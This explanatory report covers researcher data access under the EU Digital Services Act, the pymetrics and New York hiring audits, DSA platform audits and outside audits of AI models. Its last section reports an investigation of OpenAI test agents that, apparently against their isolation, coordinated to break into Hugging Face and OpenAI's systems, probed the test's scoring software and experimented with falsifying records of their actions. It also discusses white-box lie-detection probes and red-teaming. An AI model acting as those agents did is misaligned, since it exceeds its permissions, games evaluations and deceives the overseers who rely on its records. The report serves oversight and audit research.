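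Suppose a researcher suspects that a platform gives paid political videos extra distribution. If she asks for everything that affects a video's reach, the regulator may find the request disproportionate. But if she asks for a "boost score", the company may truthfully answer that it has no such thing, because it stores the information in several tables under other names. With an internal diagram of the ranking system, she could name the right tables.

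The academics in Meta's 2020 election study had the same problem, but they could ask colleagues inside the company. Under Article 40(4), each company must provide a contact point for questions about access, but the law cannot ensure that the company's staff will volunteer information a researcher didn't ask about.

The data catalogues are the main remedy. They should cover data related to the risks a company identifies in its annual assessments, and companies must update them regularly. But companies may base them on documents they wrote for advertisers or app developers, who have little need to know how moderation works. According to Bruns, Weller considers the catalogues so far underdeveloped and highly superficial.

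Companies' data catalogues differ a great deal. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, compared those published since November 2025. Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets and APIs, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu listed mainly numerical measures. The fashion retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including A/B tests and documents about moderation. This suggests that a fuller catalogue is feasible, although a shop may have less sensitive material to describe than a social network.

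The delegated regulation also requires companies to supply codebooks, records of changes and descriptions of their systems. These would be very useful for writing an application, but companies only have to give them to vetted researchers, whose applications have already been approved.

The meaning of "data" is also disputed. Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines the word. Annabell examined ten submissions that companies made to a consultation on the draft rules in late 2024. The submissions covered 15 of the 25 very large services. Amazon and Booking.com argued that data should mean only raw quantitative datasets. X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta said companies should not have to create new data or build new systems to collect them.

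Amazon's and Booking.com's definition would exclude much of what researchers need to understand a decision. For example, the TikTok team's request for internal enforcement guidelines would fail because guidelines are text. A recital in the final regulation suggests a broader reading, since its examples include data on moderation "systems and processes". A company could still contest that reading, because a recital is weaker than a definition.

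Meta has a better argument, because Article 40(4) provides for access to data, and the regulation allows for cases where a company can't provide data because they don't exist. Researchers can therefore request the results of an A/B test the company has run, but they have no clear right to order a new one. Seiling and colleagues are more hopeful, pointing out that the regulation allows "other access modalities", which could in principle include testing environments or, with users' consent, linking platform records to survey answers. No coordinator is known to have tried this, and a company would probably challenge an order to experiment on its users.

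### The case for strict vetting

The records researchers most want are also among the most sensitive. A record of what someone has seen on a platform can reveal their religion, health worries and politics, even if they never post anything. Aleksandr Kogan, who passed Facebook data to Cambridge Analytica, worked at a university, so an academic post alone is little assurance that someone will handle data responsibly. Goanta and Iamnitchi, whose own request was refused, still defend the heavy burden of proof, arguing that citizens would be disappointed if researchers could get such data without strict safeguards.

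During the consultations, platforms told the Commission that researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly. Bruns records the reply that the same companies regularly sell data. That is a good answer for public posts but less convincing for a person's complete viewing history, which X's API customers could not buy.

Sharing internal data can also put security and trade secrets at risk. Someone who knew which signals mark a post as spam could write spam that avoids them, and a rival could copy a ranking system that took years to build. Under the DSA, a company can raise either risk, but it must explain the risk and offer an alternative. If a researcher wants to know whether a spam filter wrongly removes posts in minority languages, for instance, the company might provide the filter's decisions and keep its rules secret. This seems a fair compromise, provided the regulator, which may consult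 independent experts, has enough technical knowledge to judge whether the alternative would answer the researcher's question.

Under the delegated regulation, a reasoned request legally obliges the company to share the data it covers, which gives the company a valid basis under the GDPR for sharing any personal data included. Researchers need their own legal basis, such as a task in the public interest, and must show that they have assessed the risks. The coordinator can consult the data protection authority, and a secure environment can stop researchers from taking the data away.

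On 17 September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. Under the guidelines, privacy regulators, coordinators and the Commission are to consult one another when a case involves both laws. The guidelines have chapters on subjects such as illegal content, advertising, recommendations and the protection of minors, but none on researchers' access. Coordinators will therefore have to settle many of the details case by case, such as how long a team may keep exposure histories.

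Strict vetting protects users by keeping their viewing histories away from careless researchers. Its side effect of stopping every peer reviewer from seeing the data is harder to justify, because it makes mistakes more difficult to catch. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review. One possibility is to let reviewers rerun the analysis in the same secure environment, under the same confidentiality rules, but the Irish regulator's guidance currently excludes reviewers.

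Low-risk requests could also carry a lighter burden. Monthly totals for each type of moderation decision, or the text of a moderation policy, reveal much less about individuals than exposure histories do. The regulation already requires coordinators to match the conditions of access to the sensitivity of the data. Applicants for totals still have to meet all seven conditions, but they should find it much easier to show that their security is adequate.

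### British and American plans

Boutopoulou (2026) explains in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to establish a framework for giving researchers data on online safety. The government has not yet established one. Boutopoulou is the lead author of a report an expert taskforce published on 9 September 2026.

The taskforce proposes three routes to data (Gardener, 2026, *Final report*). First, regulators would clarify when researchers may scrape public data, and a later law could give researchers firmer protection. Second, companies would make it easier for users to donate their records. Third, and most ambitiously, an independent body established by law would help to accredit researchers and manage secure access to data they cannot get by scraping or donation.

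Such a body might avoid some of the repetition in the EU's system, where researchers must be vetted again for each new project. If it accredited people once and ran its own secure environment, a small university would not need to prove from scratch that it could protect the data. Researchers would still have to know what data to request, unless the body could also inspect companies' records and tell them. Boutopoulou acknowledges that the government must first decide on the body's funding, technical design and relationship with the platforms.

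The United States has no comparable law. Boutopoulou reports that the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill, is back before the Senate after earlier attempts to pass it. Unless Congress enacts it, American researchers who want internal data must rely on a company's cooperation or a court order, or apply through Europe. Under Article 40(4), an American team could request European users' exposure histories from Meta, but could not request data for a study only of Ohio voters.

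## Audits paid for by the audited company: hiring software and large platforms

An auditor hired by a company can see the company's source code and question its staff without waiting for a regulator's order. But the company usually chooses the auditor and helps decide what the auditor examines.

Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who went to court over their plan to test hiring websites with fake profiles, have also audited a hiring company with its consent. Their employer, Northeastern University, signed the audit contract in March 2020, the same month the judge ruled that the fake profiles would be legal.

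### The pymetrics contract

The audited company was pymetrics, a startup that sells employers a screening test for job applicants. The test consists of 12 games adapted from psychological studies. An employer's best staff in a role, typically 50 to 100 people, play the games first, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their play from a comparison group's. The model then scores applicants by how closely their play resembles that of the best staff. Those in the bottom half usually get the label "Not Recommended".

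pymetrics told clients that its models complied with a US guideline on discrimination in hiring. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how they tested that claim in the summer of 2020.

pymetrics paid for the audit. The team had considered working for free, but worried that this would set a precedent that poorer auditors couldn't follow and would exploit graduate students. The company therefore paid the university a grant, and the full amount arrived before the auditors delivered their findings. pymetrics could not withhold money over a bad result.

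The auditors spent a day with pymetrics staff and received internal manuals and eight copies of the program that the company uses to build models. One copy was blank, and six came from recent work for clients. The auditors concentrated on the eighth, which included the data behind a finished model but no names. They had to work on a virtual computer that pymetrics supplied, but they did not tell the company which tests they planned to run.

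Pymetrics could review drafts and had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors made it public. The auditors had the final say over the text, though the code, data and manuals stayed confidential. They also published the contract and the budget. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. According to the paper, these four contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

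### The four-fifths rule

The guideline that pymetrics promised to follow is the *four-fifths rule*. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, a study of New York's hiring audits, explain that US agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Auditors calculate

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

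Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 50 men and 40 women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 40% divided by 50%, which is 0.8 and just passes. If the software had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate but does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

The result can depend on how auditors group the applicants, as in this invented example.

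| Group | Applicants | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 40 |
| White women | 100 | 50 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 |

The software selects 45% of men and 40% of women, and 45% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. In both comparisons, the lower rate is 0.89 times the higher one. But Black women are selected at only 0.6 times the rate of white women or Black men. The pymetrics contract excluded such combinations of race and sex. According to the paper, this was because regulators did not require testing them, and because a company that chose a less accurate model to meet a voluntary standard might face a legal challenge.

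### What the auditors found

The contract covered five questions.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or sex as inputs? | No, and they don't use obvious stand-ins such as postcodes |
| Can a client get a biased model past the checks by supplying rigged data? | The auditors tried and failed |
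| Can an employee release a biased model? | The software would allow it, but a second data scientist must review each model and a checklist of over 100 questions |
| Does the way pymetrics fills in missing data hide bias? | Some groups had more missing data than others, but other ways of filling the gaps barely changed the result |

Wilson and colleagues concluded, with some reservations, that pymetrics had passed the audit. The company tests each model on more than 10,000 past players who volunteered their race and sex, but the auditors could not establish whether these players resembled the applicants for a particular job. The auditors also had to assume that the code they received was the code in use, although a live demonstration supported this.

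### Whether the games predict job performance

The contract did not cover whether the games measure abilities that matter for the job, a serious omission because a useless test can satisfy the four-fifths rule. If an employer drew lots and selected half of each group, every impact ratio would be 1. pymetrics required its models to reach a minimum accuracy, but the auditors did not examine whether high scorers later did the job well.

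Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. She once chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. An applicant whom pymetrics rejected because of an irrelevant game would learn nothing useful from the audit.

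The auditors said in their defence that they were computer scientists and not qualified to judge psychological tests. They also argued that an audit needs a clear standard agreed in advance, and that regulators had proposed the one they used. They openly listed the omissions and urged pymetrics to publish its studies of the games, which they had seen in confidence.

The defence justifies the team's caution but not the gap in the audit, because the team could have recruited an occupational psychologist. A client who heard only that pymetrics had passed an independent audit might assume that the auditors had checked whether the test worked. In *We're using AI more and more for hiring*, Engler (2021) looked at early published audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing "will not produce accountability on its own".

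### New York City's compulsory audits

pymetrics had volunteered for its audit. New York City made audits compulsory through Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began to enforce on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Employers may use an automated tool to choose people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also tell candidates about the tool. The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the outcome.

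These auditors need much less information than Wilson's team received. They need each applicant's sex, race or ethnicity, and score or result to calculate the required figures. Most employers rent their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can inspect the vendor's code or training data. An employer's audit may include records from the vendor's other customers, as long as the employer contributes its own.

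The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, although auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it might face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

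If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor counts how many members of each group scored above the median. This method can miss a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, the ratio among those interviewed is 0.43, but the published summary would include only the 0.92.

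Missing information about applicants can also change the result. Suppose an audit covers 400 men, of whom the tool selected 200, and 400 women, of whom it selected 180. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected 50 of them. In the worst case for women, those 50 were all men and the 150 rejected applicants were all women, which would lower the ratio to 0.59. Gerchick and colleagues found that most of the 116 published audits they analysed reported ratios consistent with the four-fifths rule, but that many tools could violate it once the missing applicants are counted.

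### The search for audits at 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
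| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 5% of the employers had published an audit, and this figure may overstate how common audits are, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that deliberately included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study. The sample also favoured companies that recruit Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

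The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have published an audit where the students couldn't find it. Employers may also email the notice to candidates, and the students would not have received it because they did not apply for jobs.

The biggest difficulty is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only to employers that rely solely on the software's output, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software, one treating the score as the main factor and the other as one of several equal factors. Only the first would need an audit, and nobody outside the companies could tell which one that was. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues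 call this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

In a companion study, several auditors told researchers that clients had paid to audit a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. Another employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

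The published results are hard to interpret. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, yet people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Employers have a reason to publish only good results. The fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

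### Enforcement in New York

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know about. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller said the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

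The city had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The difference suggests that the city could have found more by checking carefully, even without new powers. The city accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

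Enforcement of Local Law 144 may become stricter. Samuel Levine, who rebuked Facebook over the NYU accounts when he was a federal official, now runs the city department responsible for it. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new data division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But it gives no example of a penalty under the law.

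### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

Large platforms cannot choose whether the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to them. Article 37 requires every very large service to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The company chooses the auditor but must provide access to all relevant data and premises, answer the auditor's questions and not influence the work. Vetted researchers have no comparable right to inspect premises or question the company.

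The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. They send their report to the company, which must explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. The public gets a version without confidential material.

Three accounting and consulting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, published in 2024. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, nearly all the audit reports contained at least one negative conclusion. But Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that only X received a negative conclusion on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

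Albert's main criticism is that auditors mostly checked procedures. Companies must assess the risks of a new feature before launching it if it could have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether the companies should have assessed any particular feature. That would have required deciding what counts as a critical impact, and the law provides no benchmark.

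Solarova and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The DSA bans adverts based on profiling if a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. EY accepted users' stated ages as sufficient for Facebook and Instagram, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 19 would count as an adult. EY also wrote that YouTube categorised minors and adults with "reasonable accuracy", but the public report gave neither the method nor an error rate.

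KPMG was more open about what it could not establish. TikTok users can change their recommendation settings, and KPMG said it lacked the evidence to determine whether these settings had worked throughout the audit period. Solarova and colleagues observed that auditors who admitted such limits tended to reach negative conclusions, while positive conclusions came with vaguer claims. The researchers saw only the public reports, and the confidential versions may contain better tests.

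They propose that auditors also use sockpuppet accounts. An auditor could set up some as children and others as adults, give them the same interests and compare the adverts shown to each group. This would test what the platform does, even if its internal documents are wrong or incomplete. Unlike outside researchers, auditors could check their results against the company's own records.

### The 2026 reports

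Companies were still publishing their 2026 Digital Services Act (DSA) reports in early December. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that child protection dominated the companies' risk assessments and the accompanying audits. Most companies now compare their practices with guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. Generative AI and scams were other common topics. Scott and Jahangir warn that the documents measure companies against the risks set out in the DSA and do not show whether users are safe.

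Under the guidelines, auditors have a firmer standard for judging how well companies protect children than they had in 2024. The consulting firm FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant with its duty to protect children for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to check the ages of all its users, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten their privacy, but FTI rejected that argument. An auditor can therefore find against a company that pays it, but cannot make the company change its policy.

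### X's change of auditor

FTI had also carried out X's first audit. The Commission was already investigating X at the time. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised auditors in many such cases to withhold a conclusion on the duties under investigation. The group reasoned that the Commission might have evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. In the first round, auditors withheld conclusions on systemic risk for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress.

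FTI ignored this advice and concluded that X had broken its duties. It found basic gaps in X's assessment of how its recommendations, moderation and adverts affected systemic risks. X said that it had assessed the risks of its data practices separately, but could not produce that assessment. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but limit their reach. FTI also criticised X for treating this policy as a way to reduce risk without considering whether it might create risk too.

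X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. X hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group, for the second audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

Companies may have good reasons to change auditors, and other EU audit rules require them to do so periodically to protect independence. There is no proof that X changed auditors because of the criticism. But if a company can replace a critical auditor with one it expects to withhold judgement, other auditors have a reason to be cautious. Bekavac and Palmieri fear that the coming audit of X's action plan on researcher access could also examine only procedures.

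### What payment and scope do to independence

The cases suggest that payment can discourage an auditor from reporting a fault, and that a narrow scope can prevent even an unpaid auditor from finding it. If Wilson's team had worked for free under the same contract, it still could not have told applicants whether the games predicted job performance.

A company that pays for an audit in advance can't threaten to withhold the fee, but the auditor can still hope to be hired again. That hope matters more to a firm that sells audits every year than to academics who do one. The DSA bans fees that depend on the result, restricts the auditor's other paid work for the same company for a year before and after the audit, and limits a firm to ten consecutive years of auditing the same service. These rules still allowed X to replace FTI after a single audit.

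A law can set an audit's scope so that the company can't choose an easy question. New York's law specifies the statistics but lets employers decide whether they need an audit. EU law specifies the duties and the services they apply to, but leaves terms such as "reasonable certainty" so loose that companies and auditors can choose a convenient definition.

Even an honest audit based on the right data is of little use to job applicants if the employer can keep the report private. The pymetrics contract dealt with this by giving the auditors the final say over the text. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the New York audits, and noticed that some employers or auditors had overwritten old ones. They recommend a central repository. New York could require auditors to send every report directly to a public register, which would also prevent employers from quietly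 replacing last year's results.

Solarova and colleagues mention state-funded audit bodies as a neglected alternative to auditors chosen by the platforms. A regulator could also choose the auditor and charge the company for the work, so the auditor would depend on the regulator for its next contract. The regulator would still have to ask for tests of how the system affects users, or the new auditor might check only the same documents as the old one.

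## What outside auditors of AI models may examine

Developers of large AI models usually choose their own auditors and agree with them in advance on the questions, as pymetrics did. OpenAI did this in July 2026, after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An *agent* is a model that carries out computer tasks on its own.

### Six days at OpenAI

Three outside researchers investigated the break-in at OpenAI's offices. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The table summarises the terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

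| | What the researchers had | What they did not have |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | The weeks or months a full inquiry might take |
| Questions | Seven, on the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the effect of the test itself | How training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a pattern, whether safeguards worked |
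| Models | Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents | Any use of the internal model that ran about 95% |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Publication | The right to describe the general terms of the work | Control over other non-public information, which OpenAI could redact |

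OpenAI also limited the researchers to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

Within these limits, they found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked. Some had also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions.

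The researchers could check whether their records were complete. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set. They then took 100 random messages, looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, and estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

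Reading the transcripts was harder. Many ran to millions of words and word fragments, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though that model had taken part in the attack. The model missed data and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule this out.

### METR and its critics

METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI had let the team return twice, answered its questions and shared more data than it had first offered. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. According to the title page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

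Some readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong were less satisfied. One called the team far too small and its questions far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The same reader praised the researchers for doing what they could, and wanted them to have access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

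METR partly concedes the point about goodwill. It writes that it relies on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission shows that the researchers had in mind the incentive the critics describe, but it does not show that METR softened a finding.

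The missing model is a more serious limitation for research. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to the model too. Nobody outside the company could rerun the test with different instructions to see what caused the behaviour. METR had transcripts but could not experiment, much like a researcher who has exposure data but cannot change the feed. In July, METR had proposed that investigations of such incidents also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

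### From black-box to white-box

Access to an AI model can mean several things, and each suits different questions.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Does the model give men and women different career advice? |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind an output | How close was the model to answering differently? |
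| White-box | Inspect parameters and activations | Does the model process a lie differently from an honest answer? |
| Training data and records | See what the model learned from and what training rewarded | Did training reward cheating? |
| Logs | Read records of the model in use | How often does it cheat outside tests? |
| Documents and staff | Read internal test results and question employees | Did the company know about the problem? |

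An auditor can have one kind of access without the others. In the Hugging Face case, the researchers had logs and spoke with staff but did not have even black-box access to the main model. Earlier in 2026, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies also supplied non-public information and approved what METR could disclose.

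Most outside testers have only black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that this is too little. A model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so a tester may miss a rare but dangerous failure. With white-box access, a tester can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure. She can also retrain a copy to see whether it can do things it normally refuses to do. Documents and training data help her decide where to look. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to state what access they had, because finding no problems means less when access was limited.

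Some experimental evidence supports their view. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an exercise in which a team with a model's parameters and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to an API did not. They also cite a study in which white-box methods for detecting deception were only slightly better than black-box ones.

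Developers have reasons to limit access. A rival could use the model's outputs to train a cheap imitation. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used APIs to work out a model's properties, extract its training data and defeat its safeguards. Training data and conversation logs can contain personal information. White-box access adds the risk that someone will steal the parameters, and the developer could never take back the stolen copy.

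A secure environment reduces the risk of theft but does not determine what an auditor may publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person familiar with past dealings said that information the companies consider crucial trade secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. In the Hugging Face report, for example, OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Both competitors and anyone trying to explain the model's behavior would want those details.

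### Trading access for queries or computing power

An auditor who can't get white-box access might ask for something else, such as more queries or more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho, of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, tested how far these can replace one another.

They trained a small neural network, called a *probe*, to carry out each audit. They then varied three resources:

- *Model access* ranged from the final output alone, through the underlying score or probabilities, to the *hidden layers*, the stages of processing between a model's input and its output.
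- *Data* was the number of queries, together with the model's responses, that the auditor could use.
- *Computing power* was the size of the probe, measured by its number of parameters.

For every combination, they trained the probe 64 times with different random settings and measured how well it did. If P(access, data, computing power) is the probe's best score, then all the combinations for which

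P(access, data, computing power) = c

are equally good, for any chosen score c. Moving between two such combinations gives an *exchange rate*. Suppose, for example, that an auditor does equally well with 1,000 queries and black-box access or with 100 queries and one hidden layer. Seeing that layer would then be worth 900 queries. If no number of queries reaches the same score without the layer, the two have no exchange rate.

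The researchers tried this on three tasks.

| | Measuring unfairness | Spotting swapped answers | Spotting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
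| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Model access | Model access, mainly to one hidden layer |

In the first task, the probe estimated a classifier's fairness gap:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters.

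The result makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs. Suppose hiring software accepts about half of each group, and an auditor estimates the gap by comparing the acceptance rates. With 50 applicants from each group, the standard error of the gap is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 10 percentage points. With 5,000 from each, it is one point. Looking inside the software would not reduce this error, because it would not add applicants to either group.

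In the second task, the probe had to distinguish honest responses from ones that a dishonest developer had swapped. When an auditor submitted an input, the dishonest developer returned the model's response to a similar input that got the opposite prediction. The probe's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

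With only the final prediction, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because an answer of "accept" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. Access to the underlying score raised the average by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by a further 0.05. The resulting average of roughly 0.69 is still far from reliable. Queries beyond about 100 helped little.

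The study's best argument for access to a model's internals is that black-box auditors assume the answers they get come from the system the company actually uses and match the questions they asked. The auditors of pymetrics made a similar assumption about the code they received.

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which language models judged whether statements were true. In some, the model was instructed to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had this instruction and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

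| Average score for spotting lies | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The 0.73 follows from the paper's statement that the extra transcripts added about 0.17. An auditor with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. The trade-off between layers and transcripts also depended on the model. For Mistral, one of the four models, additional transcripts could make up for missing layers.

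### What the exchange rates leave out

The probes scored much lower on new kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing, and deeper access made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned features specific to the lies in their training data. An auditor with white-box access could therefore still miss an unfamiliar kind of deception.

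The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, so their numbers should not be applied to a commercial language model. The exchange-rate charts show the best of the 64 runs, chosen by their results on the test data, which overstates how well the probes perform. On the other hand, a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. "Computing power" here means only the size of the probe, and the study did not test access to training data, documents or the model's parameters.

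It also assumed that the researchers knew the right answers, such as which replies were lies. Real auditors often don't have this information. In the study of the health-care algorithm, it came from the hospital's medical records.

The study is most useful as a reason for auditors to decide what they want to test before they negotiate over access. A company that refuses to show a model's internals could reasonably offer more queries to an auditor testing for fairness, but more queries would be almost useless to an auditor who suspects the company of swapping answers.

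### Protection for testers without an agreement

Someone with no agreement with a developer can still open an account and test its public model. But developers' terms typically ban attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety tester may need to do. In the US, the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made breaking these terms less likely to be a crime. The developer can still close the tester's account, as Facebook did to the NYU researchers, or sue.

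*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research or suspend researchers' accounts for it. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. For example, evaluators must not deliberately misuse confidential user data and must report weaknesses responsibly.

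Developers can fairly object to a broader promise because a researcher who asks a model for instructions to make a weapon sends the same message as a criminal, and the company may have to decide within seconds whether to block it. Researchers could register in advance, or an independent body could review suspensions. But registration would let the developer know who was testing its model, and the developer might then treat those accounts differently.

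A safe harbour also gives testers no more access than they already had. It would protect a researcher who measured bias through a chatbot's public interface, but it would not entitle her to see how the company trained the chatbot.

### What the law requires of developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. Unlike Article 40(4) of the DSA, the Act gives researchers no right to apply for access themselves.

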